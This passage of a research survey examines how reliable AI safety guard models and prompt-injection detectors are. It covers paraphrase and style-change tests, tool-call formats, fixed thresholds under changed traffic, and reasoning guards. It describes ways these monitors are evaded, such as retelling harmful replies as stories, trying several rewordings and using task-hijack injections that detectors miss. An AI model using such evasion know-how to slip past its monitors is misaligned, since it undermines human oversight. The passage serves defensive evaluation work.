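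A guard's score for a response can legitimately depend on the prompt, since "Yes, absolutely" is harmless after some questions and harmful after others. An explicit refusal is a cleaner test because it is safe after any prompt. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Llama Guard 3 8B scored a set of hand-written refusals after many different prompts. The sentence "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" had an average safety score of 0.981, but after one prompt it scored 0.96 lower than the reference refusal. Given the high average, a drop this large can have occurred on at most about 2% of the prompts.

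Llama Guard 3 seems to rely less on the prompt when the reply is clear. The three tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

In deployment, this fault would cause false alarms when a response model correctly refuses a harmful request. The opposite error would be giving a harmful reply a low unsafe score because its prompt looks innocent. That error could matter more under attack, but none of these tests measured it.

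### Paraphrased replies

Two texts with the same meaning have the same correct label, so a guard that labels them differently must be wrong about one of them. This gives a check on calibration that needs no human labels. If a calibrated guard has a confidence of at least $c$ in its verdicts on both wordings, each verdict is wrong at most $1-c$ of the time, and

$$P(\text{labels differ}) \le P(\text{first wrong}) + P(\text{second wrong}) \le 2(1-c)$$

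A guard that is 95% confident both times can therefore contradict itself on at most 10% of such pairs.

*Guarding the Meaning* measured how often paraphrasing a reply changes a guard's label. The study generated replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, and used a language model to paraphrase each reply several times. The *label-flip rate* is the share of original replies for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label at a threshold of 0.5. The paper reports this rate separately for originals whose safety scores were confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 and above), where 1 means certainly safe.

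The paper does not give the number of replies in each range. The last column shows an estimate for the "unsafe" range, based on the smallest whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Guard | Flips from "unsafe" (%) | Flips from ambiguous (%) | Flips from "safe" (%) | Replies in "unsafe" range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 | at most 22 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 | at most 36 |
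| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 | about 10 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 | about 14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 | about 18 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 | about 32 |

The guard often changed its verdict even when it had been confident that the original was unsafe, but almost never when it had been confident that the original was safe. The flip rates for "unsafe" verdicts are based on very few replies, however. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the 50% rate has a margin of error of at least 21 points.

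The contrast between 50% and 0.25% also overstates the asymmetry. The percentages for this guard are consistent with a total of about 2,000 replies, only 22 of which scored below 0.5. Of those 22, 13 had a paraphrase that crossed to "safe". Among the rest, about 11 had a paraphrase that crossed to "unsafe". Crossings were about equally common in both directions, but the rates differ because so few replies started out as unsafe. For an operator with similar traffic, rewording would be much more likely to reverse a flag than a pass.

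These rates can't be compared directly with the 10% limit, because the study sorts replies only by the guard's confidence on the original wording and counts a reply as flipped if any of several paraphrases changes the guard's verdict. Counting any flip does suit attackers who can try several wordings, since they need only one to pass.

The paraphrases are a weakness of this experiment. One small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the replies, paraphrased them and judged whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. On a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were near-equivalents. A much stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected over 90% of the true equivalents. Some of the published paraphrases change the meaning. When "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", Llama Guard 3 8B's safety score rose from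 0.21 to 0.90, but both scores may be correct.

In a simpler example, one guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41. The second refusal contains the word "unsafe", which also raised every guard's unsafe score in the one-word test.

Stronger changes of style made confident "safe" verdicts less stable too. Rewriting replies as Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama or pirate talk raised the share of these verdicts that flipped from 0.25% to 6.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 0.77% to 49.4% for the smaller Granite Guardian. Such drastic rewriting is more likely to change a reply's meaning, so part of the rise may come from the paraphraser.

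### Changes of style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) checked whether rewriting a reply in a different style changed whether it was harmful. They had a language model rewrite 100 replies from a jailbreak benchmark, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. An annotator who had not seen the original labels gave the new versions the same label in at least 99% of cases.

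Bullet points made almost no difference, but stories did.

| Guard | Harmful replies missed, of 50 (original → story) | Safe replies flagged, of 50 (original → story) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (Llama) | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |

The miss rate rose by 24 points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives 12 for WildGuard, but that is its new miss rate.) WildGuard's increase is only five replies, too few to rule out chance. The same three guards also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so the style made them more lenient in general. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter.

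Retelling a reply as a story changes its vocabulary, length and order as well as its tone. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this by leaving each reply unchanged and adding a fixed sentence or two before or after it. They tested nine additions on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals with eight automatic judges, and counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts each addition overturned. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the verdict changed when the judge was shown the same text again.

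The additions barely affected most judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.8% of its correct verdicts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lost at most 1.2%, less than the 1.5% rate at which it disagreed with itself. DeepSeek's model disagreed with itself on 4.8% of replies, more than any addition changed, so its results don't show whether the additions had an effect.

Two judges were each vulnerable to a particular addition to the harmful text. One addition overturned 19.9% of the correct "unsafe" verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model with grading instructions, and a different one overturned 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's. Additions that changed only the tone overturned about 2% of verdicts for each of these judges. The additions with large effects also made a new claim, so it is debatable whether they count as style. However, the harmful text remained in full, and people who checked 100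 of the overturned verdicts confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other ten came from wrong labels in the benchmark.

GPT-4o-mini's weakness also depended on which model had written the reply. The addition it was vulnerable to overturned 39% of its correct verdicts on replies from Vicuna and 26% on those from Llama 2, but only 8% on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama Guard 4's errors were spread evenly, at 10% to 15% for each response model. A guard's sensitivity to style can therefore look like sensitivity to the response model, which is another reason to compare response models cautiously.

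The study recorded verdicts without probabilities, but consistency across its repeated runs gives some indication of confidence. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts varied between runs on 10% of the replies with the most damaging addition, compared with 0.5% of the originals. Llama Guard 4's verdicts varied on only 0.33% of altered replies, and most of its errors recurred in all three runs. An operator who treats disagreement between runs as a sign of doubt would get some warning from GPT-4o-mini and almost none from Llama Guard 4.

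Zhou and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini different grading instructions, and the 19.9% fell to 1.7%. The original prompt already included an instruction to judge content rather than tone. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found a similar effect with one Claude Sonnet judge, whose strictness varied across instructions with the same meaning. Scores from a prompted judge therefore depend on both the model and its instructions, so an operator who edits the instructions needs to measure calibration again.

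### Tool calls, with a placebo

Guards for AI agents, which act by calling software tools, allow more tightly controlled experiments. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used 1,220 labelled steps in which a guard had to approve or block an agent's next action. They rewrote only the user's request and kept the action and its label the same. As a placebo, they changed only the spacing.

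Rewording the request in English moved no general-purpose guard by more than 1.4 percentage points beyond the placebo. The four purpose-built agent guards moved by 1.3 to 3.5 points. Translation had a larger effect, especially into less common languages. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average effect grew from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. Translating one instruction into Turkish raised the share of its steps that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

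These effects of rewording are much smaller than the label-flip rates in *Guarding the Meaning*, but the two studies measured different things. In the paraphrase study, the guard judged the reworded text itself, and a single flip among several paraphrases was enough to count. Here the reworded text was only background to the action being judged, and each rewording counted separately. The placebo is still a useful addition, because without one a paraphrase study can't separate a response to wording from a response to any change at all.

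In a companion experiment, *ToolRosetta* (2026), the same two researchers rewrote the action instead. They presented each tool call in its usual JSON format, as a line of Python and as a shell command. A program converted the calls and confirmed that it could recover each original exactly, so the experiment did not rely on a paraphraser to preserve the meaning.

The shell form raised the false-positive rates of four of the five specialised guards by 21 to 47 points. One of them, TS-Guard, went from blocking 7.8% of harmless steps to 29%. It also caught slightly more harmful steps, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless steps) fell from 0.90 to 0.83. Results for the strongest general-purpose models changed by at most 3.4 points.

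The score of StepGuard, the fifth specialised guard, did not change either. StepGuard comes from the same group as TS-Guard, but its developers trained it on examples that share a context and differ in the action. That training may have taught it to look at what an action does, though Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out that five guards are too few to identify which property is responsible.

### Prompts revealed piece by piece

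Lek and colleagues revealed prompts from left to right in steps of 10% and recomputed the unsafe score at each step. The prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of harmful questions and harmless ones that resemble them. For most existing guards, the score often jumped from low to near certainty when one fragment appeared. LLaDA-Guard's score usually rose more gradually.

The jumps that Lek and colleagues read as a sign of reliance on shortcuts can be correct. The meaning of "How do I kill a" depends on whether the next word is "process" or "person", and a good guard should react to that word at once. The jumps would be errors if the score rose before the text became harmful, or stayed high after later words showed that the text was harmless.

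One of their examples does test this. They took a request for credit card details and either moved that phrase or made the card's owner a fictional character. The phrase largely determined the existing guards' scores, and moving it could reverse the verdict. But this is one hand-picked request, and they show the full set of trajectories only as curves, without a count of how many jumps were mistakes.

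They also placed the decisive phrase at the beginning, middle or end of prompts padded with harmless filler. Several guards did much worse when the phrase came early in a long prompt, while LLaDA-Guard's F1 stayed close to its best value.

A last test used harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, with 113 prompts in each group. Granite Guardian flagged 2 prompts with one such word, 6 with two and 12 with three, and its average confidence in these false alarms rose from 61% to 71%. No other guard flagged more than 4 prompts in any group, which is too few to show a trend. The groups contain different prompts, so they may differ in more than the number of these words.

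### Surface cues, confused tasks and one-word targets

These studies suggest that guards' scores may be unreliable because the guards react to a text's surface features instead of its meaning, confuse judging the prompt with judging the reply, or are trained to predict a single verdict word.

Two of the experiments give strong evidence that surface form affects a guard's score, because they rule out a change in content. *ToolRosetta* recovers every action exactly, and Zhou and colleagues leave every reply intact. Both also found guards that hardly reacted, so only some guards are sensitive to form. Neither experiment explains how those guards became sensitive.

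Confusion between tasks explains the results with empty and reattached replies better than surface cues do, because the experiments changed only the prompt, not the reply's wording. Results from NemoGuard and ShieldGemma support this explanation. Both use separate templates for prompts and replies, and an unsafe prompt hardly affected their verdicts on replies. NemoGuard's result is the stronger evidence because it classifies replies well, whereas ShieldGemma flags few replies in any case.

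NemoGuard also predicts a single verdict word, so training on one-word targets is not enough to make a guard judge replies by their prompts, at least when the template separates the two tasks.

Lek and colleagues argue that one-word targets encourage shortcuts, because a guard can lower its training loss by finding a few telling fragments and ignoring the rest. LLaDA-Guard, which has to account for every word of the text it judges, behaved better in most of their tests. But it differs from the other guards in its base model and training data, and it reads text in both directions instead of left to right. Reading direction alone might explain why the position of a phrase affects it less.

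In one comparison using the same model weights, LLaDA-Guard was asked for a direct one-word verdict instead of its usual score. With one-word verdicts, F1 was 8 to 9 points lower on both sets of replies, but no more than 2 points lower on the three sets of prompts. The comparison favours the usual method because the developers trained the weights for it, not for one-word verdicts. It also measures only classification and ranking, not calibration.

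An experiment to separate these causes would need four versions of one guard, all built from the same base model and labelled data. Two would be trained to predict a verdict word and two to account for the whole text. In each pair, one version would use a shared template and the other would use separate templates. If an unsafe prompt raised the scores of harmless replies only in the versions with a shared template, the template would be the cause. If sudden jumps and sensitivity to wording appeared only in the versions trained on a verdict word, the training target would be the cause, as Lek and colleagues argue.

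## Fixed thresholds under changed conditions

Operators usually choose a guard's threshold once, on labelled data, and keep it while attacks, traffic and response models change. Several studies copy this practice by setting a threshold on one dataset and counting the errors it produces on others. A fixed threshold can fail because the scores have shifted, even though attacks still score higher than harmless inputs. It can also fail because attacks no longer reliably score higher, and then no other threshold would work either.

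### Prompt-injection detectors on unfamiliar data

Biswas provides the most direct test, using detectors for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a language model will read. A direct injection arrives as a prompt, and an indirect one is inside an email, table or other document. These detectors have a narrower job than general guard models, which look for many kinds of harmful content, so their error rates are weak evidence of a general guard's error rates. An operator would set a threshold for either in the same way, though.

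Three of the detectors are small classifiers that score a text: one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The fourth is a judge, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B, which answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text contains an injection. For each detector, Biswas took 399 harmless prompts from a benchmark of direct injections and set the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. Only about four prompts score above each threshold, so its exact position depends partly on chance.

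The table shows the percentage of attacks missed, then the percentage of harmless inputs flagged, at the frozen thresholds.

| Missed / flagged (%) | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (source of the threshold) | 54.8 / 1.0 | 53.2 / 1.0 | 83.7 / 1.0 | 31.2 / 1.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 16.6 | 8.3 / 19.6 | 8.1 / 8.8 |
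| Documents with harmful instructions | 65.0 / 39.7 | 21.7 / 14.5 | 90.0 / 2.7 | 46.7 / 0.1 |
| Documents with task hijacks | 69.3 / 39.7 | 69.3 / 14.5 | 96.7 / 2.7 | 80.5 / 0.1 |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words | – / 46.0 | – / 19.2 | – / 13.0 | – / 2.9 |

All four detectors caught most jailbreaks and missed most task hijacks, which are planted instructions that change what the model does without adding harmful content. The three small classifiers also missed more than half the attacks on the benchmark used to set the thresholds (first row), so a 1% false-positive rate was too strict for them even before conditions changed.

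The false alarm rate changed as much as the miss rate did. ProtectAI's detector flagged 39.7% of harmless documents, about forty times the intended rate, but only 30.7% to 35.0% of documents containing an attack. The judge's false alarm rate was lower than intended, at about one harmless document in a thousand.

To check that the missed attacks were real ones, Biswas ran the indirect injections on two language models that had no other defence. About 41% of them worked on one model and 43% on the other. ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard let through 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked, and the attacks they missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught. (Automatic rewording raised miss rates further, but also made the attacks less effective.)

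Some readers may not count every hijack as an attack. Biswas left out planted instructions that a detector could reasonably ignore, such as instructions to translate a response. Yet language translation is one of the five hijack categories, and the one that ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard missed most. Without it, their miss rates on hijacks would be 64% and 66% instead of 69%, so the finding would still hold.

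The study is also limited because all the documents come from one benchmark, the planted instruction always comes at the end, and the harmful group has only 60 attacks. The larger Prompt Guard missed 13 of those 60, a miss rate of 21.7% with a 95% interval from 12% to 33%.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) supports the result on indirect injections with other data. At their normal settings, ProtectAI's detector caught 8% of the injections with a false-positive rate of 4.2%, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% with a rate of 0.4%. Llama Guard caught 27% of the injections but 97% of plain harmful requests. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and the study also promotes its own detection method.

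### How confident the misses were

Biswas concludes that these detectors assign near-certain confidence to "safe" when they miss an attack. Their average confidence in "safe" over missed attacks (severity) was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever Biswas could estimate it, while miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%.

Much of this follows from the low thresholds, which keep severity from falling below 0.972 for ProtectAI's detector, 0.979 for the smaller Prompt Guard and 0.996 for the larger one. Biswas checked whether the missed attacks had scored just under the thresholds and found that their average scores were about half the threshold or less. But the flat severity values are still weaker evidence than they appear, because the thresholds alone would have kept severity above 0.97 for all three.

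The average score over all attacks, caught or missed, has no such floor and equals one minus the attack-conditional calibration error. On direct injections it was 0.41 for ProtectAI's detector, 0.23 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.07 for the smaller one. On task hijacks it fell to 0.15, 0.003 and 0.005, respectively. An operator who read these scores as probabilities of attack would have been badly misled on the direct injections and more so on the task hijacks.

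Pooled calibration error, the usual measure, can miss large errors on attacks. On documents with harmful instructions, the larger Prompt Guard had a pooled error of 0.062, which would count as good in many audits, but its attack-conditional error was 0.907. A detector that scored every document at zero would have had a pooled error of only 0.072 on these documents. On the hijacks it would have had 0.162, and both Prompt Guards had 0.159. The pooled error here mostly reflects the proportion of attacks Biswas put in the test set.

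A detector can have a high attack-conditional error and still catch most attacks. This one caught 78% of them because the threshold was only 0.004, so even an attack scored at 0.01 counted as caught. The average attack score was 0.093, which means that at most 19% of the attacks can have scored 0.5 or more. An operator who used the default threshold of 0.5 would therefore have missed at least 81% of them.

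### Bad thresholds and bad rankings

A new threshold can only help if attacks still tend to score higher than harmless inputs. On the hijacks, AUROC was 0.42 for ProtectAI's detector, 0.62 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.58 for the smaller one, where guessing gives 0.5. Biswas reset each threshold on the harmless documents to restore the 1% false-positive rate. The three detectors then missed 99%, 96% and 100% of the hijacks, more than before, because the frozen thresholds had caught attacks only by also flagging many harmless documents. ProtectAI's detector scored some harmless documents so high that its new threshold was 1.000.

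A further experiment suggests why. Biswas scored the same instructions alone and inside a document. Placing an instruction in a document is what makes it an indirect injection, but this raised no detector's average score by more than 0.004. The classifiers seem to react to wording and harmful content rather than to the presence of a planted instruction. If so, changing the threshold would not help them distinguish an indirect injection from the same instruction on its own.

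The judge missed 80% of hijacks at the frozen threshold, even though its AUROC on them was 0.91. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure, meaning that the scores still separate the two classes and only the threshold is wrong. The false-positive rate on the documents partly supports this explanation. It was 0.1% instead of 1%, so the threshold had become too strict and a lower one would have caught more hijacks.

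How many more is unknown, because Biswas did not test a new threshold for the judge. AUROC can't settle the question, since it averages recall over all false-positive rates and an operator uses only one. Suppose a detector has recall $r$ at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$. Recall is at most $r$ below that rate and at most 1 above it, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le \alpha r + (1-\alpha) = 1 - \alpha(1-r)$$

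A detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. Biswas reports milder cases. The larger Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.94 on direct injections but missed 53% of them at a threshold set on that same benchmark. On the harmful documents, its AUROC was 0.89, and it missed 68% with a reset threshold.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond AUROC* that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks of a given type at a fixed threshold. They tested four detectors on four language models and twelve families of jailbreak attack. These detectors examine a model's internal activity instead of reading the text as a guard does. With thresholds set on real users' prompts for a 5% false-positive rate, one detector caught 0.2% of one attack family on Llama 3, despite an AUROC of 0.918. In 11 of the 16 detector-model pairs, at least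 one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

For the same attack family on Llama 2, allowing the false-positive rate to rise from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the detection rate from 11% to 100%, because nearly all of those attacks had scored just below the original threshold. A different threshold might catch the hijacks the judge missed with a similarly small increase in false positives, but that depends on where their scores cluster. Biswas has therefore shown that the judge's threshold was wrong, but not that a better one would be enough.

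Fomin's judge, a Llama model, caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections across four wordings of its instructions, with false-positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. The best wording that Fomin considered usable caught 46%, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Fomin used a different model and different data, but a judge that ranks attacks fairly well can evidently still produce many false positives at a high detection rate.

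### Keeping to a false-alarm budget

Operators who set a threshold to meet a chosen false-positive rate need that rate to hold on live traffic. *Gate AI* (2026), which describes how one security benchmark works, uses a limit of 1% because operators report that users ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how far such a limit slips between tidy and real prompts. They first set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, the detector with the 0.2% result above flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless inputs, depending on the language model. With only 200 prompts behind a threshold, bad luck could explain a rate of up to about 9%, and most of the results for the other detectors were above that too. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of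 20 pairings of a detector with a model exceeded 5%. (The twenty include a simple text-based detector as a baseline.)

Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but it also lowered detection rates, which had depended on the higher false alarm rate. For the same detector on Llama 2, average detection over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model.

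A threshold that is safe for one response model may fail for another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) screened replies from two GPT-6 models, Luna and Sol, by their similarity to known text. It set thresholds that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either model. On 192 new legitimate replies from each, the guard flagged 15 of Luna's (8%) and 69 of Sol's (36%). Zero flags in 192 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, so chance does not explain either figure. The stricter threshold also cut correct detections among Luna's replies from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

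The new replies differed from the old ones in both the wording of the requests and the format of the source documents, so it is unclear from the study which difference caused the false alarms. The results show that a clean calibration set gives little protection once the legitimate tasks change, and that the effect can be more than four times as large for one model as for another from the same developer.

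Thresholds can sometimes transfer to new kinds of input. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that a guard trained with an extra penalty for miscalibration could keep the confidence threshold from its development data when tested on such input. The same guard trained without the penalty would have sent most cases to human review. The guard's own developers reported this result, and it concerns a threshold for automatic decisions rather than one for a fixed false-positive rate.

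### Guards that reason before they answer

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This can make them more accurate, but it tends to push their scores towards 0 and 1, which leaves an operator few useful thresholds to choose from.

Suppose a guard model scores 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe replies. It gives a score of exactly 1 to 800 unsafe replies and 50 safe ones, and 0 to everything else, so it catches 80% of unsafe replies at a false-positive rate of 5%. An operator who can tolerate a rate of only 1% can't reach it by raising the threshold without losing all 800 correct flags, because they have the same score as the 50 false positives. A guard with the same verdicts but more varied scores might reach 1% and keep most of its recall.

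In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) at Apple fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the training data for GuardReasoner, a family of reasoning guards, and tested it with and without reasoning on nine benchmarks of prompts and replies. With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items at a false-positive rate of 15.3%. When they tightened the threshold to allow only 1% false positives, it caught 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. On the XSTest replies, the reasoning version caught 97.4% of unsafe items at the 0.5 threshold and none at the 1% false-positive rate.

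To see where the extreme scores came from, researchers interrupted the guard model's reasoning after every token and measured the probability it assigned to "unsafe". For one safe prompt, that probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average across all false alarms also rose steadily and ended near 100%.

Some rise in the scores was bound to appear, because a false alarm is by definition a safe item with a final score above 0.5, whatever its starting score. The fact that the scores ended close to 1, rather than at 0.6 or 0.7, is more informative. The averages don't cover missed attacks, so they don't show whether confidence in "safe" rises in the same way. However, Chegini and colleagues' charts of the final scores suggest that errors gather at both ends of the scale.

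Two later papers report a similar loss of recall. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares a released GuardReasoner model with LeanGuard, a small classifier that does not reason. At a 1% false-positive rate, the reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful items and LeanGuard caught 44.8%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) covers guards that also accept images. The reasoning guard in that paper gave 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 and kept about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, had an ECE of 4.3%.

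These results are not independent confirmations of each other, because Dongbin Na is the sole author of both papers and the comparison in each favours a guard that Na introduces there. LeanGuard also differs from the reasoning guard in architecture and size, so reasoning alone may not account for the gap. Na did train one model with and without reasoning and found almost the same F1, but reports no recall at 1% for that pair. The comparison by Chegini and colleagues is cleaner because they switched reasoning on and off in one model.

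All three papers rely on GuardReasoner models or training data for their specialised guards, so the evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests. But Chegini and colleagues also tested general-purpose reasoning models and found the same pattern. At a 1% false-positive rate, QwQ-32B caught 16.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 30.6% without it.

Rounding may account for part of the 99.8%. Na ran the models in a 16-bit number format that has no values between 0.996 and 1. If Na also computed the scores in that format, rounding would have made different scores near 1 identical, and an operator could recover some of their order from the raw logits. Rounding can't explain the scores at zero, because the format's values are much closer together there.

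The papers seem to disagree about what happens during the reasoning. In the LeanGuard paper, Na trained a simple classifier on the guard's internal state at the verdict and applied it to earlier points. The classifier gave "harmful" a probability of about 0.67 both near the start and at the end, and the majority verdict changed on only 5% of inputs when the guard reasoned afresh. Na concludes that the guard has usually settled on its verdict before it writes any reasoning. Chegini and colleagues found that scores climb during the reasoning, but they followed only false alarms. The two findings could both be right, because an average can stay flat while scores rise on some inputs and fall on others, and a verdict can stay the same while its score moves from 0.6 to 0.99.

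Asking a model to state its confidence does not solve the problem. At the same 1% limit, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave a recall of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without it, and recall was zero on several benchmarks. This fits Hu's finding that stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, distinguishes extreme scores from overconfidence. A guard that always gives a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, so an accurate one can look well calibrated and still offer no usable threshold. The study found extreme scores in some reasoning models, including gpt-oss, and to a lesser extent in others, including Qwen3. It attributes the difference to their training but did not test this explanation.

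Reasoning does not always lower recall. In a test of whether answers about medical documents matched their sources, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its false-positive rate on this test was already low, at 2.4% with the ordinary threshold. Extreme scores are most harmful when a model makes more confident false positives than the operator can allow.

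All these studies chose the threshold on the test data, so their recall figures are the best possible under a 1% limit. A threshold set on other data could lower recall or exceed the limit.

### When the monitored model changes

Most guard models take text as input, so replacing the response model changes their input but not the guards themselves. Some safety classifiers instead take a language model's embedding of the text, which is the list of numbers the model uses to represent it internally. Updating the language model changes those numbers, so a classifier trained on the old ones may no longer classify the new ones accurately.

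Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such changes. They trained a simple linear classifier to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of Qwen models, froze it, and measured its performance again after adding artificial disturbances to the embeddings. At the largest disturbance, ECE rose from 6.1% to 26.9% according to a chart in the paper, though the text gives 1.2% and 22.6%. Accuracy fell to 52%, close to guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who monitored only average confidence might have missed this failure.

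The paper describes a disturbance of 0.02 as tiny, about one degree of rotation, and reports that it was enough to reduce AUROC from 85% to 50%. The formula for its random noise implies something much larger. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each of 896 dimensions, so its total length is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

while the embedding itself has length 1. That turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. At the largest setting, 0.15, where the 26.9% comes from, the noise is four and a half times as long as the embedding and turns it by about 77 degrees. Almost any classifier would fail on such inputs.

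Another test in the paper moved every embedding by the same small amount in the same direction. For a linear classifier, this adds nearly the same constant to every score, so the ranking should barely change. But Sahoo and colleagues report an AUROC near 50% here too, which does not fit the formula they give. They acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may differ from their simulation. The study shows that a classifier can stay confident after its inputs have become mostly noise, but it does not estimate the effect of an ordinary update.

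Tests with real updates have found smaller effects. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests frozen classifiers on two language models across twelve kinds of update, including light fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. It found that safety fine-tuning hurts such classifiers much more than quantisation alone, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same. In one case, fine-tuning a Qwen model on 256 examples of refusals lowered the classifiers' performance by 8.1 points.

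*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that, for equal amounts of training, safety fine-tuning changed the error rates at a frozen threshold more than general fine-tuning did. Switching from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version changed the false-positive rate by less than a factor of two. This change is much smaller than the collapse in the simulation, but it could still turn a 1% false-positive rate into nearly 2%. An operator who fine-tunes a response model for safety may therefore need to reset the threshold of any classifier that uses the model's internal state.

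## Experiments in correcting the scores

Researchers have tried to correct guard models' scores in two ways. Post-hoc calibration adjusts the scores of a finished guard and takes almost no compute, but in published tests it helped only a little on average and sometimes did serious harm. Training-time methods change the guard itself and have larger reported gains, but none of the three covered here was tested for calibration on a separate set of jailbreaks.

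### Three ways to adjust a finished guard

Liu and colleagues tested three post-hoc methods on their nine guards. All three are easiest to describe using the log-odds of the unsafe score $p$, $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero when $p = 0.5$.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant $T$:

$$\ell' = \frac{\ell}{T}$$

A score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. At $T = 2$ the odds become $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95 to 1, and the score falls to 0.91. A score of 0.01 rises to 0.09. Dividing the logit by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5, so the guard still labels a missed harmful item safe, but with less confidence. The developer needs labelled examples to choose $T$, usually by minimising negative log-likelihood.

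Contextual calibration needs no examples. The developer runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats the resulting score as a built-in bias to remove:

$$\ell' = \ell - \ell_{\text{empty}}$$

WildGuard gives a space character a 99.5% probability of being safe. If it scores another input as 0.99 safe and 0.01 unsafe, the correction divides each probability by its value for the space, which gives 0.99 / 0.995 = 0.995 and 0.01 / 0.005 = 2. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, the unsafe score is 2 / 2.995, or about 0.67, so the correction changes a confident "safe" to "unsafe".

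Batch calibration estimates the bias from real traffic. It takes the average unsafe score $\bar{p}$ over a batch of unlabelled items and subtracts its log-odds:

$$\ell' = \ell - \log\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}}$$

Suppose a batch contains only attacks and their average score is 0.80. An attack scored at 0.70 gets 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 for "unsafe" and 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 for "safe". Its new score is 0.875 / 2.375, or 0.37. The guard had caught this attack, but the correction lets it through because the rest of the batch was unsafe too.

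None of these methods changes the order of the scores within a test set or batch, so they leave AUROC unchanged and cannot help the detectors in the previous section that ranked planted instructions no higher than harmless text. They also cannot separate tied scores, which limits their use on reasoning guards that give nearly every item a 0 or a 1.

Isotonic regression is a more flexible alternative that fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities. But *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that neither isotonic regression nor temperature scaling guarantees the false-positive rate at a particular threshold, which conformal methods are designed to control.

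### Results on ordinary and adversarial sets

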